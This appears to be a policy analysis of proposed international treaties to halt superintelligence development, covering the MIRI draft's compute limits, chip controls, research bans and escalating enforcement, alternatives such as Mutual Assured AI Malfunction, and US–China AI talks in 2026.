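Treaty-following agents could still support those checks. As AI does more of the work of building AI, fewer people will know about a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could require the AI systems doing this work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A government could remove this behaviour, but it would need people to do so, and any of them might tell an inspector.

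## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence, enforced by sanctions and force

The strictest draft treaty on AI depends on a ban on training above a set limit, which is the hardest AI obligation to verify. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose leaders argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

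Governments could support the treaty without being certain of this. Many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and the proposal notes that industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against far less likely disasters. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. The proposal acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

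### Limits on training, chips and research

The treaty sorts training runs by the number of operations they use.

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from approved exceptions such as medical technology |

These limits are low. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model, three times the maximum, and the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois start at 100 times the maximum. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded it. Many have open weights, so the coalition could not stop people from using them, but it could forbid major changes. A separate limit of 10^23 operations applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty.

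For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to show the coalition its code and training data and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing.

The treaty also presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An accuser therefore has to prove only the size of the training run, not its purpose, which makes a breach much easier to establish. But the presumption also puts a university that exceeds the limits through carelessness in the same category as a secret state project.

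Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each state would have to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips, but only in declared facilities under continuous inspection. The coalition would have to approve every transfer and certify the destruction of broken chips. The paper estimates that 16 chips could complete a run of 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

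Better training methods would undermine these limits. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Anyone could then train it legally in a week on 16 unregistered chips. The treaty therefore restricts research into more efficient training, better AI chips, and ways to spread training across many sites. States could not fund, publish or teach any research that the coalition prohibited. Work on specific uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal if it did not advance AI's general abilities.

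### Penalties at home

Each state would have to set up an agency to enforce the research rules and pass laws that punish violators. Penalties would have to be proportionate to the violation and large enough to deter it, but the draft does not set specific fines or prison terms.

The paper says these penalties may need to be severe. It cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which punished unauthorised disclosure of nuclear secrets with fines and imprisonment, and suggests that states consider making a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence a crime against humanity. The threat of prison can deter a researcher even at a start-up that has no money to pay a corporate fine.

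The treaty would also affect many researchers who had broken no rules. Inspectors could interview people who used to work on restricted subjects, track where they now work and place auditors in organisations that might restart such research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track. They also suggest offering incentives. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills to other countries.

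### Two governments with a veto each

An Executive Council would govern the coalition, with the United States and China as its only initial members. A technical body under a director-general would handle the daily work, such as tracking chips and defining restricted research. In an urgent case the director-general could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

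The Council could make new decisions only by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto a measure against itself, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council can. Neither country would be likely to join without this power. The draft treaty has no neutral judge and relies instead on each country to watch the other with its own inspectors and intelligence agencies. That might expose a violation, but the accuser and the accused would have to settle the matter between themselves.

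### One violation, from diplomacy to force

Penalties against states begin with diplomacy, followed by economic sanctions and visa bans. If those fail, members can take "Protective Actions" to disrupt the project. These can include cyberattacks, chip seizures and, as a last resort, military strikes on the facilities. Members could take these actions against states inside or outside the treaty.

Suppose Belmora, an imaginary country, has joined the treaty but keeps 4,000 smuggled chips in a building registered as a bank's computer centre. Its leaders do not believe the warnings about superintelligence and want to train a model with 10^25 operations, ten times the limit. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, training will take 72 days.

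On day 15 an engineer tells a foreign embassy about the site, and satellite images show far more cooling equipment than a bank would need. American and Chinese diplomats ask for an explanation, and Belmora says the bank is expanding. The Executive Council approves a challenge inspection on day 20, but Belmora turns the inspectors away, citing bank secrecy.

By day 30 the members have banned Belmora's exports and barred its officials from travelling. Its companies lose customers immediately, but the training run continues because the project already has its chips and electricity.

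On day 40 one member's hackers damage the cooling system, which stops the run for three weeks and delays its finish to day 93. Sanctions might persuade Belmora's government to give way within a year or two, but the members have less than eight weeks left to decide whether to bomb the building.

A strike would destroy the chips, but copies of the partly trained model might survive elsewhere. Members would need inspectors inside Belmora to look for them, and a country that has just been bombed may not let inspectors in, as Iran has shown.

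The main weakness of the milder penalties is that they work slowly. With 400 chips, Belmora's training run would have taken almost two years, long enough for sanctions to work. Chip controls therefore make violations more expensive and also make other states less likely to need force, because a violator with fewer chips takes longer to finish training.

Scher and colleagues recognise this problem. Destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them would force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but it would also end the safe use of existing AI. They decided instead to keep the chips under supervision and trust members to act quickly.

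### Whether the strikes would be legal

The UN Charter allows a state to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. A training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. A government could argue that it was defending itself against an imminent threat to everyone, but most lawyers would find that argument hard to accept when nobody yet knows what the model can do.

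The treaty could not solve this on its own. A country that never joined has not consented to being attacked, and the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. Belmora did join, but it is doubtful that a state can agree in advance to let others bomb it. The coalition would have a stronger legal case with a Security Council resolution, which the United States and China could support but Russia could veto.

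### Countries that never join

The authors estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The treaty therefore has to cover countries that refuse to sign it.

It would do so mainly through the supply of chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines needed to print them. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, and would need the coalition's permission to sell them other advanced chips. The treaty defines advanced chips broadly enough to include the processors in ordinary phones and laptops.

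Countries outside the treaty could still rent computing power in member countries under supervision, although members could withdraw that access too. Joining would bring access to chips and possibly security guarantees. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, this would put countries that stay out at a disadvantage. Taiwan could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

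The argument is strong for countries that need new chips. US export controls have let some chips through and pushed China to make its own, but a coalition that included China would remove the most likely alternative supplier. A country that wanted to build a rival chip industry would have to reproduce one of the world's most complicated supply chains without help.

It is weaker for chips that companies have already sold. If an outsider obtained 2,000 smuggled chips, about 1.4% of the central estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024, it could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in two weeks. The coalition would have to find small stocks like this in countries that had no obligation to give it access.

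The treaty would be difficult to enforce against Russia. Russia has few advanced AI chips, so the coalition could probably prevent it from training the largest models. But years of Western sanctions have not ended its war in Ukraine, and bombing a nuclear-armed country to stop a training run could cause a much worse disaster.

The same is true of the coalition's two leaders. If either China or the United States broke the treaty, the other could impose sanctions, sabotage the project or resume its own training, but it could not safely bomb the violator. Finke pessimistically assumes that great powers would comply with an AI agreement mainly to protect their reputations. On that assumption, the treaty's heaviest penalty would fall only on countries too weak to retaliate, while the countries most able to build superintelligence would face the lightest penalties.

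The authors would answer that both governments would sign only if they had come to fear superintelligence, and then neither would want to build it. G, the gain from cheating in the deterrence condition p × F > G, would be close to zero or negative. This is reasonable, but it makes the treaty depend more on what leaders believe than on penalties. A new president or party leader who thought the danger exaggerated would again see a large gain from cheating.

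### False alarms and the risk of war

In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over stocks of chemical and biological weapons that did not exist. Evidence about computer chips could mislead governments just as badly.

Suppose intelligence agencies watch 1,000 data centres, one of which hides a forbidden run. Their methods catch 90% of real violations and wrongly flag 2% of innocent sites. They will flag about 20 innocent sites and probably the guilty one, so about 4% of alarms will be real. Inspections and the treaty's dispute process could clear most of the innocent sites, but a fast training run would leave inspectors little time.

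The proposal defends the risk of conflict by comparing it with the risk of extinction. Someone who believes a project has a 10% chance of killing everyone may reasonably accept some danger of a regional war to stop it. But few training runs just above the limit would be that dangerous, since companies had already trained dozens of larger models by 2025 without disaster. The proposal sets the limit low because nobody knows where the danger begins. That is sensible for deciding when to inspect a project, but exceeding the limit is only weak evidence that a project should be bombed. Members would need a much higher standard for using force, based on the scale of the run and what the model could do.

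### Power, research and lost benefits

The treaty would give two governments control over a technology that every country uses. They could deny approval to a rival's project, learn its trade secrets during inspections or lower the limits for everyone else. Their own citizens, particularly researchers, would also face new surveillance.

Scher and colleagues concede this but think the alternative is worse. Without a treaty, they argue, between one and ten people at a private company might control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest narrow legal powers and openness about how governments use them. These safeguards would help in a country with independent courts and a free press. China has neither, and the treaty would give its government an internationally approved reason to monitor scientists.

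They also call research bans "normally a bad idea", but they think this one is worth the lost research benefits and the damage to industry and financial markets. The exemptions protect work on specific applications, which is hard to separate from general-purpose research. A more efficient way to train a model for drug discovery might also work for a general-purpose one, and a ban on designing better AI chips would make even permitted research more expensive. People could keep using existing models, but they would lose whatever later ones might have contributed to medicine and science.

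The treaty may also be out of date. Its drafters thought in 2025 that existing models could not obviously do much to advance AI research, so they concentrated on training and left most uses alone. By late 2026 METR was measuring how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. If existing models can help discover better training methods, inspectors will have to check what people ask the models to do, which the drafters expected to be difficult and perhaps impossible.

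The training limit has also weakened. If training efficiency has kept improving at its past rate, 10^24 operations can now train a model about as capable as 3 × 10^24 could a year ago, which is enough to match DeepSeek's V3. Governments would have to lower the limit to keep the intended protection.

### A treaty that takes effect later

In 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a conditional AI safety treaty. It would let developers keep training large models that passed audits, and would stop development only if national AI safety institutes found the risk unacceptable. A government could sign it without believing that superintelligence was close, and nobody would lose the benefits of models that passed.

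But the institutes would have to recognise the danger in time. Scher and colleagues object to any plan to "pause later" because nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability. By the time the auditors noticed, the model would already exist and someone could steal it. Companies would also have built many more data centres, and governments might have secret ones.

National institutes could disagree as well. If the American institute found a Chinese model unacceptable and its Chinese counterpart did not, the dispute would resemble a deadlock in the Executive Council. A state that ignored an order to halt would still have to face some penalty, so the conditional treaty only postpones the question of force. Its advantage is that governments would decide whether to use force based on evidence about a particular model rather than a general fear of large ones.

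### Sabotage without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), describe a form of deterrence that requires no agreement. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would not bid for AI dominance because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, starting with covert interference and cyberattacks and escalating, if necessary, to strikes on data centres.

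They think this already roughly describes relations between the great powers, and want to make it more stable. Governments could tell each other in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, and build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Scher and colleagues decided against requiring remote sites, partly because many data centres are already near cities and members could probably shut them down without much harm to the surroundings.

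Sabotage avoids years of negotiation and needs no council vote. But without agreed limits, a government cannot know which project will provoke an attack, and its rivals cannot easily tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary new model. Those rivals would have no chip register or inspection rights to help them correct a mistake. A victim of covert sabotage might not know who did it and could retaliate against the wrong country.

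It would also leave AI progress largely unrestrained until some government decided that a rival had gone too far. Both approaches may end in an attack on a data centre, but the treaty gives the owner a known rule, a chance to explain and a way to prove its innocence.

### How the halt would end

Finke compared eight earlier agreements or groups of agreements, including the nuclear, biological weapons and ozone treaties, and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly cover withdrawal by a single state. An AI treaty needs rules for withdrawal and also conditions for ending the treaty, because its supporters expect to lift the limits one day.

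Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the treaty's restrictions once AI safety researchers have had years of success, experts agree that the researchers' methods work on superintelligence, and governments can prevent misuse. The goal is right, but governments could easily disagree about whether these conditions had been met.

Finke distinguishes raising the limit in steps from ending the treaty, and judges possible conditions by their accuracy, ease of verification, respect for national sovereignty and success in earlier treaties. A fixed expiry date is very easy to verify but may arrive before AI is safe. Developers could spend the treaty's final year preparing to train huge models the day after it expires, and they would know exactly when to lobby against renewal.

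A council of experts might judge safety more accurately. But if it had to estimate the overall chance of catastrophe, governments that weighed the risks differently might reject its answer. Governments could instead ask the council to check whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. But the list might omit a critical problem, so solving everything on it would not guarantee safety.

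Finke recommends that states combine a halt for a fixed period with a new organisation, set up at the start. When the period ends, the organisation would specify the conditions for safe development. Negotiators would not need to define safety before they understand it, although they would have to trust the organisation with the hardest decision in the treaty.

In extraordinary circumstances, a state could leave the treaty on four months' notice. Finke chose this period for an emergency in which an outsider obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before the outsider's opened. The notice period would have to shrink if builders became faster.

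This right to leave is hard to reconcile with the MIRI treaty, which does not let non-members keep unsupervised AI chips that could lead to superintelligence. A country that left would face the same restrictions as any other non-member, possibly including force. It could not escape enforcement by withdrawing, as Canada did under the Kyoto Protocol. But leaving would be almost as dangerous as breaking the treaty, so a government might refuse to join.

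### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The treaty cannot start without the United States and China, whose leaders met three times in 2026. At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Officials held the first one in September during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the time.

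After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that their announcements used nearly the same words, though the American text called the subject "Super Intelligence". The next exchange was due in November. Neither announcement defined an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or included a penalty for failing to report.

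Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

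Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulations that sought to control and suppress the technology, and the treaty would impose regulations of that kind.

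Bessent reported a more specific result in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), saying the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The pledge concerns military use of AI, not the power of the systems that companies build, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how it would work. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quoted Xi's call to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but did not mention the military pledge.

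It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. Xinhua's account of the summit does not mention it. Five days later, Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue only as scheduled for that month. Officials may have held it privately or counted the summit itself as the dialogue, but no agreed text on testing, incidents or limits has become public.

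Abiri called the September agreement a good first step and argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, since an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. This fits the gradual approach Scher and colleagues propose, which starts with transparency and trust-building measures and adds restrictions later. A working channel could give officials practice in sharing bad news and eventually support a duty to report incidents by a deadline.

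The later stages are much further away. The treaty would put Chinese inspectors inside American data centres and require the United States to give up its lead in AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its controls on China's access to advanced chips, and afterwards Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and they still have tariffs to settle.
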